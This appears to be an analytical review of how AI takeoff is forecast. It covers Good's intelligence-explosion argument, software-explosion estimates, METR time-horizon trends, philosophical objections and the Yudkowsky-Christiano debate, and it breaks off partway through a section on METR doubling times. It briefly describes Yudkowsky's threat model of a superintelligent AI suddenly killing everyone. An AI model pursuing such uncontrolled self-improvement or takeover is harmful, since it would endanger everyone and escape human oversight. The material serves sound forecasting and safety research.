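# Theory and Evidence in Forecasting AI Takeoff: When Formal Models Help and When They Do Not

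## What a takeoff forecast says and what it is made of

AI companies use their AI systems to help develop the next ones by writing code, running experiments and suggesting what to try next. As the systems get better at this work, the companies hand over more of it. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond it. A takeoff forecast is a claim about how fast and how smoothly that would happen. Some forecasters expect many years of steady improvement, while others expect a few months of upheaval. They also disagree about what evidence could settle the question, since nobody has yet observed a complete takeoff.

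*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, compares two of the several meanings "takeoff" has had. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff speed by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially exceeds people in virtually every domain. A slow takeoff by his definition lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measured it by economic growth. In his slow takeoff, economic output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within one year. The same events could be fast by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's if AI abilities advanced rapidly inside a laboratory that had released nothing. Most of the argument over takeoff concerns AI's abilities, which is a separate question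 from how quickly the wider economy adopts new AI.

### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued that such a machine could come up with designs superior to its own. He had no doubt that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and that people would soon be far less intelligent than their machines.

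Good's argument requires each better machine to design a still better one, a repetition that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds implicit in Good's wording. But the premises do not fix how large each improvement is or how long it takes. If the first redesign adds ten points on some scale of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, every machine is better than the last, but the total gain never reaches twenty points, however long the process continues. If each redesign instead brings the same gain but takes twice as long as the one before, progress slows down. Good came nearest to giving a rate when he guessed that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. An explosion requires a further claim about how large the successive gains are and how quickly they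 come, which most later work on takeoff tries to supply.

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. Ord uses the term broadly, including cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. In that sense, recursive self-improvement is already under way, but where it will lead is still an open question.

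Automating AI research might lead to a *software intelligence explosion*, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress that comes from better software alone, while computing hardware stays fixed. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson count nearly everything except the chips as software: the design of the neural network, the training method, the data, and the tools and prompts that developers add to a finished model. They assume fixed hardware to see whether software improvements could sustain the acceleration on their own, though they do not expect hardware to stay fixed in practice. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes this software feedback loop from two others, one that works through better chip technology and one that works through greater chip production. The software loop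 can be faster because a company can use an improved system for research almost at once, whereas new hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI alone could run AI systems equivalent to about 20 million researchers, while leading AI companies employ thousands. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, systems produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million. If the token count per working day is off by a factor of ten either way, the result is somewhere between 2 million and 200 million. The estimate assumes that AI systems with expert ability would need no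 more computing power to run than today's systems do.

Those automated researchers would improve the software, and better software would let the same chips run more researchers or more capable ones. Several factors slow this feedback loop. Good ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. Progress also requires computing power for experiments and data for training, and some tasks may be hard to automate. A training run can take three months or more, no matter how many researchers there are.

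An intelligence explosion was a thought experiment for decades, but Chan and co-authors now treat it as a near-term possibility. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. They judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Progress during an explosion would be too fast for ordinary policymaking to keep up with, so governments would have to prepare beforehand, based on a forecast.

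### Whether, how much and when

People often conflate three questions: whether AI progress will accelerate, by how much, and when. Good's paper shows why they need separate answers. Besides making his argument about machines designing machines, Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his timing but barely affects his argument about what such a machine could do. Conversely, a forecaster could correctly predict the year AI research becomes fully automated but be wrong to expect an explosion, because the extra researchers might only just offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

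The question of whether a takeoff will happen is about whether progress will keep accelerating. If automation made research five times faster and had no further effect, progress would be quick but steady. In a self-sustaining acceleration, each round of improvement makes the next one come faster. Eth and Davidson conclude that this feedback probably outweighs diminishing returns.

*How much* has two parts: how fast progress becomes and how long it stays fast. Speed is usually measured by the *pace of progress*, which is how fast AI capabilities improve relative to their historical rate. A tenfold pace for one month produces ten months of ordinary progress, while a threefold pace for five years produces fifteen years of it. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence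 explosion will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

Forecasts of *when* takeoff will happen rest on different evidence again, mainly about how soon AI can do the research. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI systems could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Sarma and colleagues point out that human-level AI could arrive soon and still improve gradually from there, so an early date does not imply an abrupt takeoff.

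### The parts of a forecast

Any takeoff forecast, whether written in equations or prose, relies on five things: a quantity to track, past data on that quantity, a functional form, estimates of that form's parameters, and an explanation of why the form should keep holding.

The quantity is an AI's *time horizon*, the working time a skilled human needs for tasks that the AI completes with 50% probability. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures it. GPT-4's time horizon is about four minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this is a statistical estimate, not a direct physical measurement like the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. The estimate depends on METR's 228 software tasks and on the statistical model that converts successes and failures into minutes.

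Economic models of the feedback loop often track software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do. Efficiency is far easier to measure than intelligence. But Ord observes that a model built on it describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of workers grows while their ability stays fixed, so it does not model the intelligence explosion itself.

METR's data begin in 2019. Nearly all such data come from years in which people did most of the research, which is a weakness for a takeoff forecast because the forecast is about what happens when people no longer do. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* similarly warns that extrapolation is often the more reliable guide for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but a poor one for tasks that AI cannot do at all.

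A *functional form* is the type of equation a forecaster chooses, such as an exponential or a power law, as distinct from the numbers put into it. METR chose an exponential for time horizons, so the main number to estimate is the doubling time, which is constant in an exponential. According to Chan and colleagues, it was roughly seven months at first and has been about three months since 2024. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the time horizon by about 11, and a three-month one multiplies it by 256. Two people who agree on the quantity, the data and the form can therefore still make very different forecasts if they use different doubling times.

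The METR trend lacks a causal explanation. METR estimates time horizons without using release dates, and the exponential growth appeared when it plotted those estimates against time. Nguyen and Fithian call the observed growth "entirely empirical". Good's argument, by contrast, consists almost entirely of a causal explanation.

*Extrapolation* means fitting a curve to past data and continuing it forward. *Formalisation* means writing an argument as explicit definitions and equations, so that others can check its assumptions and consequences. Formalising Good's argument requires specifying how to measure "better", how a machine's ability affects the rate at which it improves its successor, and how long each round takes. Sarma and colleagues think one such model, which Davidson published in 2023, is valuable mainly because it makes assumptions explicit in this way. It showed that whether a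 forecaster gets a gradual or a rapid takeoff depends largely on how fast they assume automation will proceed. They add that the inputs for automation are highly uncertain and dominate the model's output.

### One record, three futures

A small example shows why the functional form needs a defence. Suppose some measure of AI ability starts at 1 and doubles every year for four years, giving 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. With *t* for the number of years, here are three curves that follow this record closely:

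- an exponential, 2^*t*
- an S-curve that levels off at 100, given by 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.48^*t*)
- a hyperbola, 1.05 / (1 − *t*/16)^9.64

| Year | Exponential | S-curve | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.4 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 45 | 97 |
| 8 | 256 | 78 | 838 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 94 | 13,400 |

Up to year 4, every curve stays within about 5% of the record, but by year 10 the highest is more than a hundred times the lowest. The hyperbola shows *super-exponential growth*, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising. It also shows *singular growth*, because the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, here year 16. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do that. A forecaster who uses such a curve expects it to fit only for a while.

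With perfect measurements, the exponential would fit best, because the invented record is exactly 2^*t*. Real measurements are much rougher. Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of METR's tasks, the human working time is an expert's estimate, because METR had no valid timings from people who had done the task. Errors in such estimates can easily hide a 5% difference between curves. Four more years of data would distinguish the curves, but by then the forecast would be of little use. To choose between them in year 4, a forecaster needs outside knowledge, such as a reason to think there is a ceiling and that it is near 100 rather than 100,000.

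Such a dispute has already arisen over real data. METR had fitted an exponential to its time horizons. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the same data and found that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, had already passed in June 2025. They accepted that the data alone could not rule out either curve, so they added a theory in which AI ability is the product of two technologies, the base model and its trained reasoning, each of which rises and then levels off. New models soon performed better than the fitted S-curve predicted. This is evidence against a ceiling as low and as near as the one they had estimated, but an S-curve with a much higher ceiling could still fit the results.

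Forecasters disagree about what to rely on when the data don't settle a question. Some think nobody should trust a trend to continue without understanding the process that produces it. Others trust a trend with a long record more than theories about why it must bend, and Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs extrapolators* blames "exponential blindness" for people's tendency to underestimate AI progress. Still others, such as Ho and Whitfill in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, think that the existing data and assumptions are shakier than most people realise and that new experiments are now the best way to improve on them. Many people combine these views. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls a full understanding of the process the best guide, but advises anyone without one to assume that a trend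 will last about as long again as it has lasted already.

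## The argument that explanation must come first, and the replies

The idea that a forecast needs an explanation behind it is much older than AI. Its best-known defenders in philosophy start from a stronger claim, which is that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge at all. Karl Popper made that claim in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against Marx and other thinkers who believed they had found the laws of history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the argument in five steps:

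1. The growth of knowledge strongly affects history.
2. Nobody can use scientific methods to predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism, which tries to provide one, fails.

The argument depends on step 2. Popper's reason was that people cannot know today what they will find out only tomorrow. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he expected population to outgrow the food supply. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about farming and birth control. AI research consists of finding things out, so if step 2 holds without exception, nobody can forecast a takeoff.

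The physicist David Deutsch extended the argument when Joe Walker asked him, in the podcast *Against Bayesianism*, why nobody can predict the future of civilisation. Deutsch gave the example of energy. A forecaster in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity. Even one who knew about nuclear power would have wrongly predicted that it would replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming, because nobody in 1900 could foresee the environmental movement that turned against it.

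Deutsch accepts predictions that follow from a good explanation and calls the rest prophecy. Deutsch admires an example from a Jules Verne novel of about 1870, in which Verne argued that there must be land at the South Pole. Verne's reason was that the southern seas have more icebergs than the northern ones, and icebergs come from glaciers, which form on land. Verne did not base the conclusion on explorers having found continents everywhere else. By this standard, extending a curve of AI ability is prophecy, however well the curve fits, because it does not explain the trend.

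Some of Deutsch's followers now use the argument against AI forecasts, including *AI 2027*, a detailed takeoff scenario from 2025. *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q how will AGI be built*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, endorses an argument of this kind and adds that nobody should think human-level AI is just around the corner until researchers have promising ideas for solving each of the fundamental problems in the way.

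### Predicting content and predicting rates

Popper's reason is that anyone who could describe tomorrow's discovery in full would already have made it. This supports a narrower claim than step 2, because people can predict that a discovery will come, or how much better a machine will get, without being able to describe how. For decades chip companies planned on doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, well before their engineers knew how to fit the extra ones in. An insurer can estimate roughly how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. If AI progress comes from many small discoveries, their combined effect may be much steadier than the effect of any one of them.

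The argument has more force where progress depends on a few large discoveries. A curve fitted to METR's time horizons before 2024 would have missed the faster doubling that followed. Such changes make forecasts of a rate uncertain, but that is a much weaker objection than Popper's claim of logical impossibility.

Popper left room for some predictions. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog essay on the book's preface, quotes him as accepting that economists can test a theory by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that, for Popper, most scientific predictions are conditional: if X happens, Y will follow. Astronomers can predict an eclipse outright because they combine conditional laws with the knowledge that the conditions hold, and because the solar system is isolated and repetitive enough for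 those conditions to persist. Popper thought modern society was nothing like that. He did not deny that trends exist or that noticing them is useful, but he held that a trend depends on conditions and can reverse when they change.

Deutsch's requirement that every prediction rest on an explanation is harder to answer, but it rules out fewer forecasts than critics of AI forecasting suppose. Deutsch also admires the prediction in *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, in which the dissident Andrei Amalrik argued from the weaknesses of the Soviet system that it would collapse around 1984. Deutsch says Amalrik was off by five years, though the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, seven years after that date. Amalrik was making a dated forecast about a whole society, whose members kept learning in the meantime. If his forecast was legitimate, a forecast of AI progress that gives its reasons can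 be legitimate too.

Deutsch's admirers disagree about how far the argument applies. Brett Hall, who presents a podcast on Deutsch's ideas, says people can't predict human behaviour, and Masrani argues against him in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* that they can.

For forecasting takeoff, the useful part of Popper's argument is his point about trends. A forecaster who extends a trend should be able to say what conditions it depends on and whether those conditions will last.

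### Measurement without theory

Economists have had the same argument in a more practical setting. In 1946 Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell published *Measuring Business Cycles*, which followed hundreds of statistical series through booms and slumps while assuming as little economic theory as possible. In a 1947 review called "Measurement Without Theory", Tjalling Koopmans objected that nobody can choose which series to measure without some idea of what matters. More seriously, he argued that knowing how prices, wages and output have moved together isn't enough to predict what would happen if a government intervened to change one of them.

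Rutledge Vining replied in 1949 that Koopmans was asking for too much too soon. Statistical tests require a hypothesis, and researchers often get their hypotheses by exploring data. Vining also doubted that Koopmans was right to start from a theory built up from the decisions of individuals. Koopmans had compared the work of Burns and Mitchell to that of Kepler, who found regularities in the motion of the planets before Newton explained them. The comparison can also be used to defend Burns and Mitchell, since Newton would have had much less to explain without Kepler. METR's exponential trend is likewise a regularity found before there was a theory to explain it.

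Robert Lucas developed the point about intervention in "Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique" (1976). Governments were using large models with equations fitted to past behaviour. Lucas argued that people's behaviour depends partly on the policy they expect, so a new policy changes the behaviour and the old equations stop holding. In the standard example, high inflation had for years tended to go with low unemployment, which suggested that a government could create jobs by tolerating higher inflation. But once workers and companies expect high inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear. In the 1970s the United States had both high inflation and high unemployment. McDonough makes a similar point about Marx, whose published account of the weaknesses of capitalism showed capitalists what they needed to fix.

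Lucas accepted that fitted equations could forecast well in the short run, as long as policy stayed the same. His critique therefore applies to extrapolation only when something changes the system that produced the data.

Automating AI research is a change of this kind, although the mechanism has little to do with expectations. Until recently, companies decided how many researchers to hire, and their work produced progress in AI. When AI systems do the research, progress in AI also determines how much research gets done. Data from before the change contain very little information about how strong that feedback is.

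Suppose a company with a steady 1,000 researchers has doubled some measure of AI ability every year. The record fits the rule "ability doubles every year" and the rule "ability doubles with every 1,000 researcher-years of work" equally well. If the company then adds AI systems that do the work of another 9,000 researchers, the next doubling still takes a year under the first rule but only about five weeks under the second. More data from the years with 1,000 researchers would not help determine which rule is right, however precise the measurements were.

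The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument about computer chips in 2013, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* discusses. At the time, the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every year and a half. Yudkowsky asked whether it would still take that long if the engineers thought a million times faster than humans. If thinking were the only thing that took time, the doubling would take 47 seconds. In practice something else, such as building the factories, would become the limit well before that, but a year and a half would still be a strange guess.

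Lucas's argument doesn't show what the new trend will be. The effort rule could also fail, because ideas get harder to find or because ten times as many researchers need ten times as many chips for their experiments. A trend can also survive a large change in what produces it. The Industrial Revolution, for example, is hard to spot on the graph of British economic output that Astral Codex Ten reproduces. Lucas proposed modeling the things that stay the same when policy changes, such as what people want and what technology can do. The counterpart in AI would be a stable relationship between research effort and progress, which formal growth models are meant to describe.

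### Apes, reactors and the slightly worse AI

Yudkowsky debated the matter with Paul Christiano in September 2021. Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) had argued for a gradual takeoff. Yudkowsky went through it section by section in an online chat, and Christiano then joined in. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is the transcript.

Christiano's argument has two premises. The first is that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. The second is that the slightly worse one will change the world almost as much. If both are true, AI will have large and growing effects for a period before it has its largest ones.

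Yudkowsky accepts the first premise but calls it nearly empty, because people can find a precursor for anything in hindsight. He thinks the second is false. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of the ideas and a tenth of the transactions, and no earlier company had most of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value. A small difference in technology can make a large difference to what a system can do, which can make an even larger difference to its effects.

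Yudkowsky's main evidence is the step from apes to humans. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as people but far less than a tenth of people's effect on the world. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks like making hand axes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains can also do nuclear engineering. Since evolution changes only a few genes at a time, there must be brain designs for which a small change greatly widens the range of abilities.

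Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for technology or science, so large, easy gains could go unused for a long time. But AI companies are trying to make their systems useful and will pick up such gains as soon as they can. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. Sales jump overnight when the company finally sets one up, but very few companies make that mistake.

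This reply seems to give a good reason to expect fewer jumps in AI than in evolution, but it doesn't show that AI companies would recognise such a gain before they stumbled on it, which is what Yudkowsky doubts. The ape example shows that a jump is possible, but a single case is almost no help in forecasting speed. Astral Codex Ten still uses it to estimate a timescale for AI, though it calls the comparison forced. The seven million years since the split from chimpanzees are about 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared, and 1.4% of the history of AI is about a year.

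Yudkowsky's other analogy is a nuclear reactor. A neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, and the multiplication factor is the average number of these that go on to split another atom. If a reactor starts with 1,000 neutrons, after 10,000 generations it will have none left if the factor is 0.999, but about 22 million if it is 1.001. Yudkowsky expects self-improvement to have a similar threshold, below which each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size and the process dies out.

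The reactor is a counterexample to the general claim that a smooth change in the cause must produce a smooth change in the effect. But the speed of a chain reaction depends on how long each generation takes. Neutron generations last a small fraction of a second. If they lasted a month, a reactor with a multiplication factor of 1.001 would need 58 years to double its output. So the analogy supports a sudden takeoff only if a round of AI improvement is short or the multiplication factor rises well above 1 soon after passing it.

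Christiano replies that AI will overtake human researchers when it is roughly as fast as they are, and that doubling its impact should take about a year at that point. He questions why AI would overtake people only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds. After that, he expects progress to speed up, with AI doubling the speed of research, then perhaps doubling it again within six months and again within three. Both of them therefore expect an acceleration, but they disagree about how much warning there will be.

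### Choosing a reference class

A forecaster without a trusted theory can look at how similar things have gone in the past. These similar things form a *reference class*, but AI belongs to many such classes. Among inventions, Yudkowsky prefers comparisons with the atomic bomb, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and AlphaGo, a program made by the AI company DeepMind that beat the best human Go players. Christiano prefers comparisons with chess programs, ships and computers, most of which improved gradually. A forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing the class that gives it. Astral Codex Ten uses an old name, "reference class tennis", for the resulting exchange of analogies.

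Choosing a good comparison requires a small theory of which similarities matter. Christiano's theory is that a newcomer with a large budget can leap ahead when few people work on a problem, as DeepMind did in Go, where single programmers had written some of the earlier systems. Big jumps are rare when many well-funded teams compete, because they have already found the cheap improvements. Christiano guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development in 2021 and expected trillions before a takeoff, so AI should behave like a crowded industry by then.

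Christiano and Yudkowsky each rely on both explanation and past cases. Christiano's trust in smooth trends rests on an explanation, even though Yudkowsky presents the dispute as one between understanding and curve-fitting. Yudkowsky argues for looking inside the process but keeps returning to the analogy with apes, an inconsistency that Astral Codex Ten points out.

### What they could find to bet on

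Yudkowsky said that recent AI systems had surprised people with gradualist views. Christiano replied that nobody can claim this sort of victory without having predicted something beforehand, and he asked Yudkowsky for predictions.

Christiano had already made a clear prediction that could turn out false. He predicted that takeoff will be slow, by which he meant that world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output currently grows just under 3% a year, so it doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

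The weakness of Christiano's prediction is that it may come true or fail too late to help anyone. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow adoption to keep economic growth near 5% a year until a superintelligent AI suddenly kills everyone. In that case, economic statistics would look ordinary until the end, and nobody would be left to see that Christiano was wrong. Christiano suggested betting on whether world output would grow 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, but noted that Yudkowsky couldn't collect until the catastrophe came. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude growth that came from a pandemic rebound, and the two did not agree on terms.

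Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing computer code. Christiano expected it to earn less than $10 million a year at first, with its value then doubling annually. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised if it had stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. The obvious bet was on whether its income would grow smoothly or in jumps, but they could not agree on how to measure jumpiness. Income is also a poor measure of ability, because competition can keep a useful product's earnings low.

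Yudkowsky was confident about the eventual outcome, and the theory allowed many ways of reaching it. That position is coherent and sometimes correct, but a forecaster who spreads probability over many outcomes deserves little credit when one of them happens. Christiano made riskier predictions, and some were wrong. For example, Christiano predicted that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, would lose ground to other companies with a stake in AI as rivals eroded its profit margins. In June 2024 Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world. This counts against Christiano, but it isn't evidence for Yudkowsky, who had declined to make a different prediction.

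They also lacked an agreed measure of AI progress. When Christiano asked whether one could measure the speed of AI research, Yudkowsky asked what would go on the vertical axis. Christiano suggested the computing power needed for a fixed task, or players' ratings in Go. In a later conversation (Christiano and Yudkowsky 2021), Yudkowsky offered EfficientZero, a system that had reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play, as a possible refutation of the gradual view. But he struggled to work out how many frames its predecessor, MuZero, would have needed. Without that number, nobody could tell whether EfficientZero was a jump or the next point on a steady trend. METR's time horizons now provide a common measure, at least for software tasks.

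Christiano and Yudkowsky did bet on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Christiano recorded the bet in 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave this outcome an 8% chance and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. The stake was one "bit" of credibility, the amount a forecaster gains for giving the actual outcome twice the probability that a rival gave it. If no AI had succeeded, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, since 92% is not much more than 84%.

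Yudkowsky won the bet in July 2025, when Google and OpenAI announced that experimental models had each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Neither forecaster had known in 2022 how such a model would work, but their odds were still meaningful, which Popper's step 2 seems to rule out. The result is weak evidence about takeoff, though. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than anything AI had solved, so the medal depended partly on which problems came up. The bet was also mainly about timing. Christiano had written that losing might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, but a gold medal in 2025 is compatible with either a gradual or a sudden takeoff.

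### Whether the subject is science

Eight years before Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff, the mathematicians David Sumpter and Olle Häggström argued over whether such questions belong to science. In an October 2013 guest post on Häggström's blog, Sumpter called the intelligence explosion, and much other futurism, nonsense. He wrote that scientists build models, test their predictions against data and revise them, and that people discussing an intelligence explosion were not doing this.

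Häggström (2013), who was agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion would happen, replied the next day in *No nonsense*. Häggström accepted Sumpter's description of science but not the conclusion. Nobody in 2013 could directly test a claim about an intelligence explosion around 2100, but the same is true of climate scientists' claims about the distant future. Those claims count as science because they follow from things people can test, such as the greenhouse effect and the carbon cycle. Häggström also noted that nobody has tested whether a newborn baby would survive half an hour in a tank of fuming nitric acid, yet chemistry and physiology leave no doubt that it would not.

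Häggström also read Sumpter as arguing that an explosion was very unlikely because it would be much harder to achieve than a robot that stays upright in a gust of wind. That doesn't follow, because a much harder task can be nearly as likely to succeed. Häggström had finished all 16 half marathons he had entered on one course, and put his chance of finishing the next at 0.97 and of completing its first 500 metres at 0.995, though the whole race is many times harder. A commenter objected that a half marathon is just the first 500 metres repeated 42 times, and preferred the example of rockets. In 1919 the best rockets barely flew straight, but that was little evidence about whether anyone would reach the Moon 50 years later.

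Sumpter replied in the comments. He denied having called an explosion unlikely, but conceded that the topic lay somewhere on a scale of scientific support. By "nonsense" he meant that it fell below the level at which he would fund research. He added that climate science ranked higher because it had more data, and that more thought would not make up the difference. He said he could build models based on Moore's law, bioengineering or programs that play quiz games, but had no data for choosing between those that predicted an explosion and those that did not.

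Häggström won the argument about definitions, because a claim about the far future can be scientific if it follows from tested parts. Popper explained the prediction of eclipses in the same way. But Sumpter's complaint about the data was fair, and in 2013 it was close to decisive, since the climate comparison works only if the tested parts exist. Forecasters are better placed now that they have measurements of AI ability and of how much research AI does, but they would still need a tested law connecting research effort to progress, as the counterpart of the greenhouse effect.

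### Exploratory engineering

Some predictions about future technology need no new scientific laws. *Exploratory engineering* means using known physics to work out in detail how people could build something they cannot build yet. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) proposes applying this method to the period after AI takes over AI research.

Epoch AI starts from the common claim that a few years after that point, AI systems will be building molecular nanotechnology and spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. The claim assumes that AI will improve very quickly, which Epoch AI finds plausible. It also assumes that a huge and brilliant workforce is enough to produce these technologies within a few years, an assumption hardly anyone has checked.

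To check it, a researcher would choose one technology and define it exactly, make specific assumptions about the AI workers, such as how many there are, how fast they think and what machinery they control, and then estimate how long the job would take them. Epoch AI knows of only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that the system's capacity could double in weeks. Studying a single technology also avoids relying on economic output, which can be a poor guide to what people care about. Measured output growth could even fall while robots were transforming the world.

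The main precedent is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who in 1903 worked out what a rocket would need to reach space, 41 years before one did. His equation gives the speed a rocket gains by burning its fuel:

Δ*v* = *v*ₑ ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

Here *v*ₑ is the speed of the exhaust, *m*₀ the mass of the rocket with its fuel and *m*₁ its mass without. Escaping the Earth takes a speed of about 11.2 kilometres per second, ignoring losses on the way up. Burning liquid hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second, so the fuelled rocket must weigh about 12 times as much as the empty one, which is difficult but possible. With gunpowder, whose exhaust speed is roughly 1 kilometre per second, the ratio would have to exceed 70,000. Tsiolkovsky could therefore rule out gunpowder and recommend liquid fuel without building anything. Epoch AI's other example is Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed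 relaying radio and telephone signals around the world through three satellites in fixed positions above the equator, about 19 years before it was possible.

Epoch AI admits that it picked these cases to make its point and that the record might look much worse if anyone could see all the failures. This is a serious problem, because without the failures nobody knows how often the method works. Epoch AI responds that showing a plausible way to build something is easier than saying when it will exist. That is true, and it fits both examples, since each man was right about what could be built. But the proposed research ends with an estimate of how long the work would take, and neither example shows that anyone can estimate this accurately.

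Other critics object that nobody can model a superintelligence. Epoch AI suggests modelling something weaker instead. If a researcher showed that a billion AI systems, each as good as the best human experts, could develop nanotechnology in a few years, smarter systems could presumably do it at least as fast. If the researcher found no way for the billion systems to do it, smarter systems might still find one, but the failure would at least show which further abilities they needed.

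Exploratory engineering takes the abilities of the AI workers as given, so it covers what AI could build during or after a takeoff but not how fast AI itself would improve. A similar calculation for AI research would need a counterpart to Tsiolkovsky's exhaust speed, which he could calculate from the fuel's chemistry. The closest counterpart is the amount of progress that a given increase in research effort produces, which forecasters have so far had to estimate from the historical record.

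## Fitting a trend and continuing it

Forecasters extend METR's series of time horizons more often than any other record. These forecasts have been better than many critics expected, but they depend heavily on which years a forecaster fits and which abilities METR's tasks can measure.

### From test results to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method, which begins by timing people. Since then, METR has paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares these people to new hires or freelancers because they have never seen the project before.

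Each AI then attempts the same tasks, normally six times each, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success *p* to the task's human time *t*:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *α* is higher for more capable systems, and *β* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is 50%. At that point *p*/(1 − *p*) equals 1 and its logarithm is 0, so log₂ *t* = *α*/*β*.

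Suppose an AI has a time horizon of one hour, meaning it succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, and its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. Its odds on two-hour tasks are then 1 to 2, a success rate of 33%. By the same rule, it succeeds at 20% of four-hour tasks and 80% of 15-minute tasks. These rates are averages over groups of tasks, and the success rate on an individual task can differ. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

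Finally, METR plots the time horizons of the leading models against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height, and draws the best-fitting straight line. A straight line on this scale represents exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. METR's first line accounted for 98% of the variation. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic growth, and both fitted much worse.

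### One starting point, three rates

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), an update that increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, gives a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025. The doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

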